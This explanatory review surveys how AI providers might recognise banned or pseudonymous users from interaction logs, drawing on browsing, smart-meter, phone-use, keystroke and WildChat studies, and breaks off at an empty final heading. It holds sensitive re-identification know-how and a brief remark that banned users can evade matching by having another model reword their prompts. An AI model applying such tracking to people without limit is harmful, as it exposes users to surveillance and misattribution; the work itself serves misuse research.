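# Recognising pseudonymous users of AI systems from their interaction logs, and what it can do for misuse attribution

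## What does it mean to recognise an AI user by behaviour?

Behavioural recognition means telling people apart by their habits, such as how they type, which words they favour or the order in which they visit websites. A habit measured for this purpose is called a behavioural biometric. Researchers first studied typists, phone owners and people browsing the web, and in 2026 they extended the idea to people who use chatbots and coding agents. Many of these users are pseudonymous, meaning the service knows them only by an account or identifier that does not state who they are. The service still keeps an interaction log for each account, which is a time-ordered record of prompts, replies, clicks and calls from other programs. If the log shows a user's habits clearly enough, a company could use them to establish which account, person or group is responsible for a harmful use of its system (misuse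 attribution) without checking everyone's identity documents.

Suppose a provider bans a user for trying to build ransomware with a coding model. A few days later, the same person signs up again with a new email address, bank card and network connection, so no identifier matches the old account. The provider wants to know whether the person it banned is back, but it has only the logs of the two accounts.

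In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who, in February 2026, carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, that killed eight people, according to DW (2026). In a letter to the Canadian government after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the company already had a system meant to catch banned users who open new accounts. The shooter still had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary did not describe the signals the system uses or say when the shooter opened the second account, so this failure is not evidence against behavioural matching in particular.

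### Four different tasks

"Recognising the user" can refer to several jobs, and a method that does one of them well may be no use for another.

A provider may want to confirm that the person using an account is still its usual user. Security engineers call this session monitoring or continuous authentication. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards agency writes for government log-ins, list the signals a service may use for it: the pattern and timing of use, typing cadence, device and browser characteristics, location and network address. This takes little evidence, because the user has already claimed an identity by logging in, and the provider only has to compare the current session with that account's past. Mistakes also do little harm, since a wrongly suspected user can usually log in again. Session monitoring can't detect someone who returns under a new account,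 because that person is the new account's usual user. It still matters for attribution, because if a thief takes over an account, the thief's actions will otherwise look like the owner's.

Linking the new account to the banned one is harder because there is no claimed identity to check. The provider must compare the new account with every banned account whose logs it has kept, and most new accounts will match none of them. It needs enough logs from both accounts, and it needs to know how similar two strangers' logs look when they are doing the same thing, because two people who both want ransomware will use many of the same words. A successful link shows that the two accounts have the same owner, but not necessarily who that is. When one of the records belongs to an account or person the provider already knows, the match is a re-identification.

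When a provider suspects that a batch of accounts belongs to one operation but nobody has been banned yet, it has to compare the accounts with each other and sort them into groups. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this task, grouping anonymous conversations by author, and scores the result by precision and recall. Suppose an algorithm puts five conversations in a group, four of them by the same author, who wrote eight in all. For each of those four, precision is 4/5, the share of the group that is really the author's, and recall is 4/8, the share of the author's conversations that the group contains. An operation is less clearly defined than an author, though, since three people working from one script may look like a single user, while one person running three projects may look like three. Shared prompt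 templates, payment details and working hours can link such accounts even where personal habits do not.

Naming a person requires a record that already carries a name, which behaviour alone can't supply. The record might be a payment card, a signed blog post in the same style, a remark that reveals the user's name, or an identity check, in which the user shows a government document and often a selfie. If the provider is 90% sure that the new account belongs to the banned user, and 90% sure that the name on the banned account is genuine, it can be only about 81% sure of the name, assuming the two possible errors are independent. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the provider worked in the other direction, from a public name to an account.

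The word "identification" causes some confusion here because it is used in two senses. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, 2013), a guide for internet engineers, uses it to mean linking information to an individual to infer who they are. In biometrics, it means picking the right entry from a list, and the entries may be only account numbers.

### What the provider has to work with

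Only part of the user data described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's privacy policies is behaviour. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists the network address, browser type and settings, the date and time of each request, the features a person uses and the actions they take. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* covers names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment information, and the model's input and output text.

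| Record | Behaviour? | What the returning user has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes: wording, punctuation, subject, way of giving instructions | Nothing, unless they try to write differently |
| Replies | Mostly the model's own, though they depend on what the user asked | Nothing directly |
| Times and actions | Yes: working hours, pace, features used, when they retry or give up | Nothing, unless their routine changes |
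| Device and network data | No: these describe a machine or a connection | The connection, and possibly the device |
| Email, phone and payment data | No: these are identifiers | Email and card |

Later prompts in a conversation can be a less reliable guide to a user's own style, because people tend to pick up a chatbot's vocabulary as they go. For this reason, *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026), a study of 1,034 users of a public ChatGPT interface, kept only the first prompt of each conversation. Typing rhythm is harder to use. NIST counts keystroke patterns, typing speed and mouse movements as biometrics, but a prompt that arrives at a server in one piece contains no record of how it was typed. A provider would have to record the keystrokes in the browser or app, which it cannot do when another company's program sends the request.

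Device and network data are often the quickest way to connect two accounts, but they can mislead. Cooper gives the example of several people who share a network address and are all blocked when a service blocks the address because of one of them. Cooper calls this kind of harm misattribution. Matching accounts by habits can cause the same harm with less warning, because the people it confuses may have no connection to each other.

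### Scores, thresholds and errors

A matching program compares an unknown record, which biometric researchers call a probe, with a stored one and computes a similarity score. Often it first turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that similar records get similar lists. Someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a match.

How to judge the result depends on the question being asked, and Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011) set out the standard ones in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*. Verification tests whether a person is who they claim to be, which for logs means testing whether two records come from the same person. Identification compares the probe with a gallery, the set of known users. In closed-set identification, the right person is certainly in the gallery, and the program only has to pick them out. In open-set identification,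 the person may not be in the gallery, so the program must first determine whether they are. Recognising the returning user is an open-set problem with the banned accounts as the gallery, which Phillips and colleagues call a watch list when the gallery is small.

The true acceptance rate (TAR) is the share of genuine matches that the program accepts, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of strangers' records that it accepts. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, and Phillips and colleagues stress that no setting gives both the highest TAR and the lowest FAR.

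Patel and colleagues provide a worked case. One of their methods, TF-IDF, counts words and two-word phrases and gives more weight to those few other users share. They compared genuine prompts with the user's own average, and strangers' prompts with the closest match in the gallery. Scaled up to 10,000 genuine prompts and 10,000 from strangers, their rates come to this:

| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Genuine prompts accepted |
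|---|---|---|
| Lenient (FAR 38.1%) | 3,810 | 6,190 |
| Stricter (FAR 1%) | 100 | 1,660 |
| Very strict (FAR 0.1%) | 10 | 340 |
| Strictest (FAR 0.01%) | 1 | 230 |

At the lenient setting, the program wrongly accepts 38.1% of strangers' prompts and wrongly rejects 38.1% of genuine ones. This shared figure, called the equal error rate (EER), is useful for comparing methods, but no provider would want to run a ban system at that setting. The bottom row is the least reliable because each round of the experiment had only about 206 strangers with at most 20 prompts each. That is about 4,100 prompts in all, so an error rate of one in 10,000 amounts to less than half a prompt. Patel and colleagues reached that rate by interpolation.

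Another summary, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine match scores above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and this method gets 0.623. Yet in the closed-set test the same method, paired with a standard classifier, picked the right user 63% of the time from a list of more than 800, where guessing would succeed about once in 800 tries. The closed-set program never has to decide that someone isn't on the list, which is most of what a provider looking for banned users would need it to do.

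For comparison, NIST requires that a biometric used for login accept no more than one impostor in 10,000, and recommends that it reject fewer than 5% of genuine users. Even then, NIST allows it only alongside a physical device. Recognising users by their prompts is far less accurate than that. The contrast is a little unfair, because NIST's limit applies to a single comparison, while Patel and colleagues compared each stranger with a whole gallery of users, any of whom could produce a false match.

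That difference changes what a 1% FAR means. In verification, it is the error rate per comparison. In open-set identification, as Phillips and colleagues define it, it is the share of strangers whose best score anywhere in the gallery passes the threshold. If the error rate per comparison is 1% and the comparisons are independent, an innocent newcomer checked against 100 banned accounts has roughly a 63% chance of matching at least one. Pham and colleagues use a third definition, in which a stranger counts as an error if the program wrongly accepts even one of their conversations, and a known user counts as a success if it gets even one of theirs right.

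Choosing the threshold is difficult, even in face recognition. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes the usual threshold as needing careful tuning and often being unreliable in real use. The paper instead proposes storing several images of each person and checking where the top candidate's other images rank. The same method might work for an account with many sessions, since a true match should resemble more than one of those sessions.

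A method that can't pick out one user may still reduce the number of candidates. The anonymity set is the group of users among whom the real one can't be told apart. If working hours and vocabulary rule out all but 40 of 10,000 new accounts, the returning user's anonymity set shrinks to 40. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) defined the set for people sending messages over a network, and for most of their analysis they assumed that an observer learns nothing about the sender from a message's content. That assumption fails for a chatbot, because the provider is the recipient and has to process the message to answer it.

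### Habits must differ, and they must last

Any method that recognises users by behaviour requires that habits differ between people and that each person's habits stay stable over time. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2021), the international vocabulary for biometrics, includes both conditions in its definition of a biometric characteristic, which must yield "distinguishing" and "repeatable" features. A rare phrase that someone uses only once does not help to find them again, and neither does a habit of always writing "please fix this", because thousands of other people share it.

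Patel and colleagues conclude that users are distinctive across the population but inconsistent from one prompt to the next. They measured ten features of style, including word length, punctuation and the share of nouns. These features picked the right user only 24.9% of the time, the worst result of any method they tried, but had the highest d′, at 0.95. This measure is the gap between the average genuine score and the average stranger's score, divided by their typical spread. The inconsistency is plausible, since a request for code has shorter sentences and more digits than a factual question from the same person. The distinctiveness is doubtful, because d′ ignores which average is higher. The AUC for these features was 0.276, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so strangers usually scored *higher* than genuine users. With only ten features and hundreds of users to compare against,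 a stranger will nearly always resemble somebody. The features do carry some information about the writer, since 24.9% is far above chance, but the large d′ is not evidence of this.

Stability over time is easier to see. When Pham and colleagues gave their matching program older conversations, its success fell, though they attributed part of the fall to a changing mix of known and unknown users. For a returning user, a gap of a few days may matter less than a change of project. If the banned account's conversations were about ransomware and the new account's first one is about a tax form, the provider needs to find habits that stay the same across subjects. A fair test would compare the same person on different tasks and different people on the same task, since a program tested only on users with different interests may have learned to recognise the interests. Banned users also have a motive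 to disguise their writing that ordinary users lack, and they can do so by having another model reword their prompts before sending them.

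## How well do browsing, app and typing logs identify people?

Most research on linking people's records by their habits has used web browsing data, because advertisers and network companies collect so much of it. In *Clickprints on the Web* (2006), Padmanabhan and Yang asked whether a website could recognise its visitors from a few simple measurements, such as the number of pages they viewed and how long they stayed. They called a pattern that distinguishes one visitor from the others a clickprint. A single visit rarely contains one, since a big news story can bring in millions of people who all read the same article and leave. They therefore grouped each user's visits and searched for the smallest group size at which a program could tell the users apart.

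The paper explains the idea with two made-up users. The first views 10, 6 and 12 pages in visits of 30, 20 and 15 minutes. The second views 5, 3 and 7 pages in visits of 40, 10 and 15 minutes. A single visit of six or seven pages could belong to either user. Over three visits, the first averages 9.3 pages and the second 5, which distinguishes them. Their average time does not, because it is about 22 minutes for both.

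In real browsing data, it took between 3 and 16 visits to tell users apart, and more as the number of users grew, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication. Three visits were sometimes enough to distinguish two people. In one example, accuracy rose from 86.7% with 7 visits to 99.4% with 51. Padmanabhan said it was unclear whether the method would work for 100 million users. According to a footnote in the paper, even a perfect method could not name anyone.

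### From a day of browsing to a list of candidates

Later studies looked at which websites people visit, and most used the same basic method. In *Rethinking Fingerprinting*, Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025) applied it to far more users than anyone had before.

Their program first counts how often a person visited each of the 10,000 most popular websites in 24 hours. The result is a frequency vector, a row of 10,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. It leaves out search terms and individual pages.

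The program then weights the counts by TF-IDF, the method that Patel and colleagues applied to the words in prompts. TF-IDF usually multiplies each site's count by the logarithm of the ratio of total records to records containing that site. Suppose 20,000 of 25,000 browsing days include a certain search engine and 25 include a model railway forum. Someone who uses the search engine 40 times and the forum 3 times gets a weight of about 9 for the search engine (40 × ln 1.25) and about 21 for the forum (3 × ln 1,000).

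Next, a classifier is trained on days of browsing from known users. Earlier studies mostly used naive Bayes, a statistical method that estimates how likely each known user is to produce a given mix of visits. Crichton and colleagues used a small neural network with one output per user. Given a day of browsing from an unidentified user, the network ranks every known user by score, and the top-ranked user is its prediction.

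Crichton and colleagues also measure the right user's rank in the list of candidates and treat it as the size of the anonymity set. If the right user is eighth, the set has eight people. They can do this only because they already know who the right user is. A company with the same list would not know how many candidates to include.

### Recognising people who were not in the training data

A classifier like this can choose only among the users in its training data, so a provider would have to retrain it after banning another account. Embeddings avoid this problem because the network learns to give two records from the same person embeddings that are close together.

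Researchers often train these networks with a method called triplet loss, which comes from face recognition. The network receives three records at a time: an anchor, a second record from the same person (the positive) and a record from somebody else (the negative). It then computes

loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + margin)

where d is the distance between two embeddings. With a margin of 0.2, a positive at distance 0.5 and a negative at 0.6, the loss is 0.1, and the network adjusts itself to reduce it. Once the negative is at least 0.2 farther away than the positive, the loss is zero and the network learns nothing more from that triplet. For this reason, researchers often choose the most confusing stranger they can find as the negative.

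Vamosi, Platzer and Reutterer (2022), in *AI-based Re-identification of Behavioral Clickstream Data*, trained a network this way on the browsing of 4,000 members of a US web panel from January to June 2018. The network saw only the order in which people visited websites, not the times. Vamosi and colleagues then matched the July browsing of 1,000 of those people to the nearest embedding from the earlier period. The nearest embedding belonged to the right person 49.9% of the time, against 0.025% for guessing, and the right person was among the nearest five 65.6% of the time.

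They also tried to hide people by replacing some of their visits with other people's. With 30% of the visits replaced, the network still found 26.6% of people, but with 60% replaced it found only 1.1%. However, the network had been trained on browsing by the same 4,000 people on the list, so this experiment does not show that the method works on people outside the training data.

The best evidence for that comes from electricity meters. Energy companies often give each household a new random identifier every week before sharing meter data, so that nobody can follow one household for long. This is much like a user repeatedly opening new accounts. Cretu, Rusu and de Montjoye (2024), in *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust...*, trained a network on 40 weeks of hourly readings from 5,139 British households. The network turned each week of readings into an embedding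 of 32 numbers and correctly matched one week to the next for 54.5% of the households. For another 5,139 households not used in training, it correctly matched 52.2%. Comparing the raw readings of this second group directly worked for only 6.3%.

So nearly everything the network had learned about telling households apart applied to households in general. A provider could use the same approach to add a newly banned account to its gallery by storing one more embedding. Accuracy still depends on the size of the gallery, and it fell to 29.2% when Cretu and colleagues searched among 67,309 households, most of them new to the network.

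### Browsing habits among 150,000 users

Crichton and colleagues studied whether a tracker could recognise a person again after an identifier changed, such as when the person deleted their cookies. Their data came from customers of a Japanese security company who had installed its Internet Explorer toolbar and agreed to share their browsing for research. The data cover 25 months, from January 2019 to February 2021, with about 150,000 users on an average day and more than 1.1 million in all. In the main tests, they trained a classifier on all the browsing before a cut-off date, then used it to match single days of later browsing to users.

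The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high. F1 dropped steeply as the first 10,000 users were added, then levelled off, staying near 0.4 from 50,000 to 150,000 users. That is low for a program that has to give one answer, but remarkably high given that it is choosing among 150,000 people.

The anonymity sets look better. At the largest scale, more than 55% of the browsing days had an anonymity set of fewer than 10 people, and more than 69% had one of fewer than 100. Yet the average set was about 8,000, so the remaining days, fewer than 31%, must have averaged more than 25,000 candidates each. A typical day of browsing therefore either comes close to identifying the person or reveals very little about who they are. Crichton and colleagues found the same division when they sorted the days by how fast anonymity fell. For the average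 toolbar user, 81% of days became identifiable, but most users also had at least one day that stayed completely anonymous. Returning often to obscure sites made people easier to find, while visiting many different sites, or mostly popular ones, made them harder to find.

The first five page requests, which take a minute at most, let the program remove 78–85% of a user's anonymity across the toolbar data and two older datasets. That can still leave many candidates, since removing 85% of 25,000 people leaves 3,750. The program needed 1,000 to 2,000 requests to reach its best F1 scores.

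#### Do the habits last?

Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, tested separately whether browsing habits differ between people and whether they last. Among 2,148 German web users, 95% had a unique list of four most-visited websites. To test whether the lists lasted, they split ten hours of each person's browsing into two consecutive halves and compared them. Using the ten most-visited sites, they could re-identify 80% of people, but they leave open what happens over longer periods. An earlier study, *Why Johnny Can't Browse in Peace*, found a wider gap between uniqueness and stability: 69% of users had a unique browsing history, but only 38% of repeat visitors' fingerprints stayed identical over time.

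Crichton and colleagues tested much longer gaps. They picked 25,000 people who had browsed on at least 15 days in every three-month period, trained the classifier on 90 days of their browsing, and moved this window progressively further into the past. F1 fell gradually from 0.571 with no gap to 0.339 with a gap of 540 days, while the average anonymity set grew from 422 people to 1,784. If chat habits lasted as well as this, a provider could still get some use out of the logs of an account it banned a year and a half earlier. However, the people in this sample used the same browser steadily for two years, probably at work, and their habits may be more regular than most.

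#### Adding up several days

The largest improvement came from pooling, which means combining the evidence from several sessions before choosing a user. For each day of browsing under a new identifier, the classifier gives every known user a probability. To give busy days more weight, Crichton and colleagues multiplied each probability by the number of requests that day. They then added up the results for each user and attributed all of the days to the user with the highest total.

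Crichton and colleagues tried this on 25,000 people with at least 50 days of browsing each after the cut-off. With all 50 days pooled, F1 reached 0.821, compared with about 0.57 for the same model working day by day. Adding a second day raised it to about 0.73, and days beyond the tenth improved it little. In the same test, the program picked the right user in 71.5% of cases, a separate measure from F1.

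Pooling also made it easier to identify households from electricity meter data. Cretu and colleagues averaged each household's weekly embeddings before comparing them, and accuracy rose from 55.5% with one week on each side of the comparison to 73.6% with two and 84.2% with four. A single unusual day or week can look like somebody else's, but oddities tend to cancel out over several days or weeks, as Padmanabhan and Yang had expected.

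Accuracy also depends on how much past data the tracker has. Crichton and colleagues found that 15 to 25 days of earlier browsing were enough for nearly the best results.

### Why earlier studies reported higher scores

Earlier studies that matched single days of browsing reported accuracies of 73% to 88%, with at most a few thousand users. The difference arises partly because the numbers of users were small and partly because most of the researchers assigned days to the training and test sets at random. If someone planning a holiday visits the same booking site every day for a week, a random split puts some of those days in each set, and the program can recognise the person by those visits. A real tracker can learn only from the days before the identifier changed, and by then the person may have booked the trip and stopped visiting the site.

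Crichton and colleagues measured the effect by running their own model on data from two of the earlier studies. They used 1,244 users from each dataset and first gave each user 18 random training days and two random test days. The university datasets also recorded much more activity per day, because they captured traffic from whole devices and not only page visits in a browser. So in the next step Crichton and colleagues cut that activity down to the level of the toolbar data, and finally they split all three datasets by date. The F1 scores were:

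| Dataset | Random split | Random split, equal activity | Split by date, equal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| German university, 8 weeks | 0.893 | 0.769 | 0.640 |
| Italian university, 4 weeks | 0.875 | 0.790 | 0.680 |
| Japanese toolbar, 25 months | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.636 |

Splitting the data by date instead of at random lowered the scores on the two university datasets by 0.13 and 0.11, about as much as the loss of activity did. The score on the toolbar data hardly changed. That dataset covers two years, so a randomly chosen training day is usually far from the test day and reveals little about what the person was doing in the week of the test. The random split had therefore inflated scores mainly in the short studies.

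Even the date split leaves out some of the difficulty of identifying people. Crichton and colleagues included only people with at least one day of data on each side of the cut-off, so the correct person was always among the candidates. They acknowledge that including newcomers and people who had left would probably lower the scores. They also did not try to track people across devices.

Crichton and colleagues calculated their highest score, an F1 of 0.869 among 100,000 users, rather than measuring it in an experiment. The calculation combines pooled browsing habits with browser fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its technical settings. Andriamilanto and colleagues had earlier linked such fingerprints with error rates of 0.61% for both false matches and missed matches. Among 25,000 users, that would produce about 78 false matches for every true one. If browsing habits first cut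 the list to a few dozen candidates or fewer, far fewer people remain who could be confused with the right one. The toolbar did not collect browser fingerprints, so Crichton and colleagues took the error rates from the other study and assumed that people's devices and browsing habits are independent. They warn that this may make the combination look better than it is, because something like the choice of browser could affect both. Nobody has tested the two methods together on the same people.

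### Phones and keyboards

Logs of phone use identify people less well than browsing does, though still far better than chance. Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Screen Time*, studied users of an app called one sec, which is meant to help people cut down on their phone use. It records each time someone opens one of a chosen set of apps. Danish teenagers, who joined through an online panel, had a fixed list of ten social media apps, while German and worldwide users picked the apps themselves. Schmitt and colleagues cut each person's log into an earlier and a later half and tried to match the halves. They described each half by the share of openings that went to each app, the times of day and week, and how often the person went from one particular app to another. The table shows how often the right person came first:

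| Group | People | Timing only | Apps, timing and switches | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish teenagers | 243 | 18.5% | 22.2% | 0.4% |
| Germans aged 14–25 | 262 | 13.7% | 21.8% | 0.4% |
| Users worldwide | 1,467 | 8.3% | 15.3% | 0.07% |

The right person was among the top five for 30% to 42% of people, depending on the group. The method was a simple comparison of proportions, without a trained network, and the logs covered fewer than four apps per person on average. Fuller logs or a better model might identify more people.

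The timing column is the most relevant one for AI services, because a service has the arrival time of each request even if it ignores the text. The worldwide figure probably reflects geography in part. Schmitt and colleagues had all the times in a single standard time zone, and when they sorted users by weekly pattern, the groups seemed to follow the time zones people lived in. But timing alone also identified more than one in six of the Danish teenagers, who all lived in one time zone and kept similar school hours, so geography can't explain that result.

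Researchers have studied typing rhythm for longer. They usually measure how long a person holds each key and how long they take to get from one key to the next. Results depend heavily on whether everyone types the same text. *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation in a Global Pandemic* (2020) describes an early method by Monrose and Rubin that compared the average delay between pairs of keys and how much that delay varied. It recognised 90% of typists when they all copied a fixed text, but only 23% when they wrote freely. When everyone types the same text, the program can compare the same key pairs each time, but two free texts may share only some of them.

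Prompts are free text, so the lower figure was long the relevant one. Newer methods have recovered most of the loss. According to the same paper, verification error rates on free text had fallen below 5% by 2020, although nobody yet knew how well the methods could pick one typist out of a large population.

*TypeNet* (2020) used deep networks designed to recognise large numbers of typists from little text per person. Earlier work on free text had covered no more than several hundred users. Of the best earlier methods that the paper reviews, one made almost no errors but needed samples of 500 keystrokes, which is longer than many prompts. Another accepted 81.6% of genuine users at a false acceptance rate of 0.1% after only three seconds of activity, but its dataset contained just 37 people.

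### What should carry over to chat logs

The finding about pooling is the most likely to hold for AI services. An account gathers many conversations under one identifier, much as the toolbar gathered many days of browsing, so a provider doesn't have to rely on a single prompt. But pooling assumes that one person wrote all the prompts. If three colleagues share an account, the result is an average that may not resemble any of them. The weights would probably need to change too, because a day with many page visits reveals more about a person's browsing, while a very long prompt may be mostly a document or code that somebody else wrote.

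Embeddings should be useful here, as in the meter study, because a provider can't retrain a model each time it bans someone. It could train the network on its many ordinary users with long histories, then apply it to banned accounts. This works only if people who misuse the system differ from each other in the same ways ordinary users do. The smart-meter network performed almost as well on new households, but those were customers of the same company, measured in the same weeks.

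The slow decline over 540 days is less certain to hold for chatbot logs. People return to the same bank, newspaper and email service for years, and these routines make up much of a browsing fingerprint. Few people ask a chatbot the same question every day. What they type depends more on their current project, and a TF-IDF model gives the most weight to rare words, which often belong to a single project. Splitting the data by date would expose some of this weakness, but only if the test period is long enough for people to have moved on to other work.

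An AI company also sees less of a person's life than a web tracker does. Crichton and colleagues assumed a tracker that can watch someone across many websites. A narrower view can still distinguish many users. When Oliveira and colleagues counted only visits to the 100 most popular sites, the five sites a person visited most still formed a unique list for 82% of users. But an AI company usually sees only its own service. Padmanabhan and Yang, who studied single websites, pointed out that clickprints depend on what a site lets people do, and that a site with one page and no links would probably have none. A chat window has few things to click on, so most of the differences between its users have to come from what they write and when.

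None of the people in these studies were trying to avoid recognition, either. Vamosi and colleagues came closest to testing a disguise when they randomly swapped visits, and swapping 30% of them cut the network's success almost by half. That is still a mild test, because random swaps leave a person's other habits unchanged, while a rewriting tool can change every prompt in an account. Changing when they work is harder for most people, so their timing may stay recognisable even after a tool has disguised their wording.

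## How much do chatbot prompts reveal about who wrote them?

Researchers who study chatbot users have less data than the browsing studies had, because companies keep most conversation logs private. One of the few large public logs is *WildChat*, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected by offering free use of two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, through Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Users didn't need an account but had to agree to let the researchers collect and share their conversations. The log held 1.04 million conversations by the end of April 2024, after about a year of collection. Both of the main studies in this section use this log.

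WildChat's users had no accounts, so its conversations aren't labelled by author. Instead, the dataset includes a hashed version of each network address, a code that stays the same as long as the address does but doesn't reveal it. Researchers usually treat each hashed address as one user, which gives a total of 204,736 users. Some, including Pham and colleagues, also require the browser and language settings to match.

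A hashed IP address identifies a user less reliably than an account does. Someone who chats from home and from work appears as two users, and Zhao and colleagues noticed that some addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. Several people can also share an address and appear as one user. In *WildVis*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use their search tool for the WildChat log to find an address that seems to belong to an immigration firm, whose prompts contained clients' personal details. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, which uses a later and larger version of WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks because they had too many conversations, countries, states or languages. These were less than 0.2% of all addresses but produced about 21% of the conversations.

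Patel and colleagues argue that such errors can only make users harder to recognise, so their results are a lower limit on what is possible. That is true when one person is split between two addresses, because a program that correctly matches the two is marked wrong. But when several people share an address, the errors can make users seem easier to recognise. If five employees of an immigration firm all write visa letters, a program can match their prompts by subject and be marked correct, as if they were one person. Patel and colleagues chose the WildChat users with the most prompts, and these are the most likely to be shared addresses.

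### How people phrase their requests

WildChat contains good evidence that people have lasting habits of phrasing. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, used a version of the log that separates what a person asks for from how they ask. In "Please write a template email for school", the task is the email and the phrasing is "Please" followed by a request. The researchers followed 2,032 regular users and counted the different tasks and phrasings each had tried.

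Users kept bringing new kinds of task at a steady rate but soon introduced few new phrasings. Zhu and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that a typical user has tried about 14 kinds of task after 20 conversations but only three or four kinds of phrasing. Most users had settled on their phrasings within about five conversations, and those phrasings differed from user to user. The average distance between two users' phrasings stayed at about 0.156, while one user's successive phrasings were only 0.08 to 0.11 apart.

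Behavioural matching needs habits that differ between users and last over time. The differences are small, though, and many people share any single habit. Of 1,911 users, 318 wrote "please" in their first five conversations. They used it in about 29% of their later conversations, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. So the habit lasts, but by itself it only narrows the search to hundreds of people.

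Hicke and Tomlinson found similar stability in about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, whom Microsoft identifies more reliably, by logins and cookies. Individual users' sentence lengths and kinds of task changed very little over six months. Hicke and Tomlinson also warn that WildChat's users are unusual, and most resemble the heaviest users of Copilot.

### Comparing two whole conversations

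*The Chatbot Knows It's You* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a program can recognise a WildChat user. Its benchmark, WildAuth, has 1,755 dialogues by 442 users, with at least two dialogues per user and at least four turns per dialogue. The task is verification: the program receives two dialogues and decides whether the same user wrote both. No user appears in both the training and the test data, so the program must learn how people differ in general.

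The test has three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the program has to distinguish pairs of dialogues by the same user from pairs by two users chosen at random. It can do much of this by topic, since a person who asked about tax law last week may well ask about it again. At the medium level, the two different users always discuss the same topic, so a shared topic no longer points to a shared author. At the hard level, the two dialogues by the same user are always about different topics, such as finance and cooking.

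Wang and colleagues' method, which they call UMA, compares the two dialogues in four ways:

- **Content.** A network called LUAR turns each dialogue into an embedding. The name "content" is a little misleading, because other researchers trained LUAR to recognise authors whatever they write about.
- **Style.** The program measures word length, range of vocabulary, punctuation, formatting and spelling mistakes, among other things.
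- **Interaction.** This covers the time of day, how long the user takes to respond, how often they change the subject, and whether they paste the chatbot's replies back in as new prompts.
- **Personality.** The program estimates five personality traits from the emotional tone of the words, using classifiers trained on student-style essays. Wang and colleagues don't need the estimates to be right, only to come out the same each time for the same person.

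For each of the four, a simple classifier gives a probability that the two dialogues have the same author. A fifth classifier, the base model, uses all the measurements together. UMA then combines them:

score = R(base) + α × ω × R(average of the four)

R means the program uses a pair's rank among all pairs instead of its raw probability. α is the number between 0 and 0.4 that worked best on the training data. The weight ω is exp(−2σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the four probabilities, so ω shrinks as the probabilities get further apart. For example, if the probabilities are 0.70, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.80, their average is 0.75, σ is 0.04 and ω is 0.92. If they are 0.20, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, the average is still 0.75, but σ is 0.37 and ω is 0.48, so the average counts for about half as much as in the first case.

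The table gives the AUC for UMA and for three simpler methods, which read only the user's side of the conversation.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short character sequences, compared directly | 0.901 | 0.783 | 0.702 |
| LUAR alone | 0.958 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| OpenAI's text embeddings | 0.965 | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| UMA, user's side only | 0.982 | 0.949 | 0.921 |
| UMA, chatbot's replies only | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.887 |

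Character sequences do well when topic helps, but lose about half of their advantage over guessing when it doesn't. UMA loses much less, which is the best evidence so far that something about a chatbot user stays recognisable from one subject to another. LUAR or OpenAI's embeddings alone achieve most of UMA's accuracy at the hard level. Adding personality to the other three signals raised the AUC by only 0.008, and weighting by disagreement raised it by 0.0005, which is negligible in a test of 1,724 pairs.

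The 0.921 calls for caution because the hard test involves only 68 users, and a few of them probably dominate it. A user with 4 dialogues contributes at most 6 same-author pairs, but one with 40 can contribute 780. If all 442 users had written four dialogues each, which is about the average, WildAuth would contain 2,652 same-author pairs. It has 9,315, so a small minority of very active users must supply most of them. The score therefore reflects how recognisable those users are more than how recognisable the typical user is.

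Wang and colleagues also don't fully explain how they selected users. They mention only the two filters, at least two dialogues and at least four turns, but about 38,000 WildChat conversations have more than ten turns, so they must have narrowed the sample in some other way too. They don't say which strangers they used at the hard level either. If they reused the medium level's pairs, in which strangers always share a topic, a trained program could score well by learning that a shared topic indicates two different people.

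#### Harder topics and shorter conversations

Wang and colleagues sorted the hard-level pairs by how badly UMA had misjudged them, to find out what makes users hard to recognise. Users were easiest to recognise in creative writing and role play, since people express themselves freely there. Many of the pairs that UMA wrongly attributed to one person involved technical help or legal questions, presumably because people write about these subjects in much the same way. In conversations about feelings and personal matters, UMA made the opposite error and attributed one person's writing to two people, because the same person could write so differently from one conversation to the next.

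This is only a rough guide, because the counts cover all 12,924 pairs at the hard level, including the 11,200 in the training data. If it is right, it is a problem for misuse attribution. A request for help with ransomware is technical, so the accounts a provider most wants to tell apart may be among those that look most alike.

Longer dialogues are also easier to match. UMA found the largest share of genuine matches among the longest 5–10% of dialogue pairs, and the share fell as shorter pairs were included, most steeply at the hard level. Wang and colleagues set the minimum of four turns because they found almost no usable signal in shorter conversations. The average WildChat conversation is below that minimum, at about two and a half turns.

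### Recognising users by the chatbot's replies

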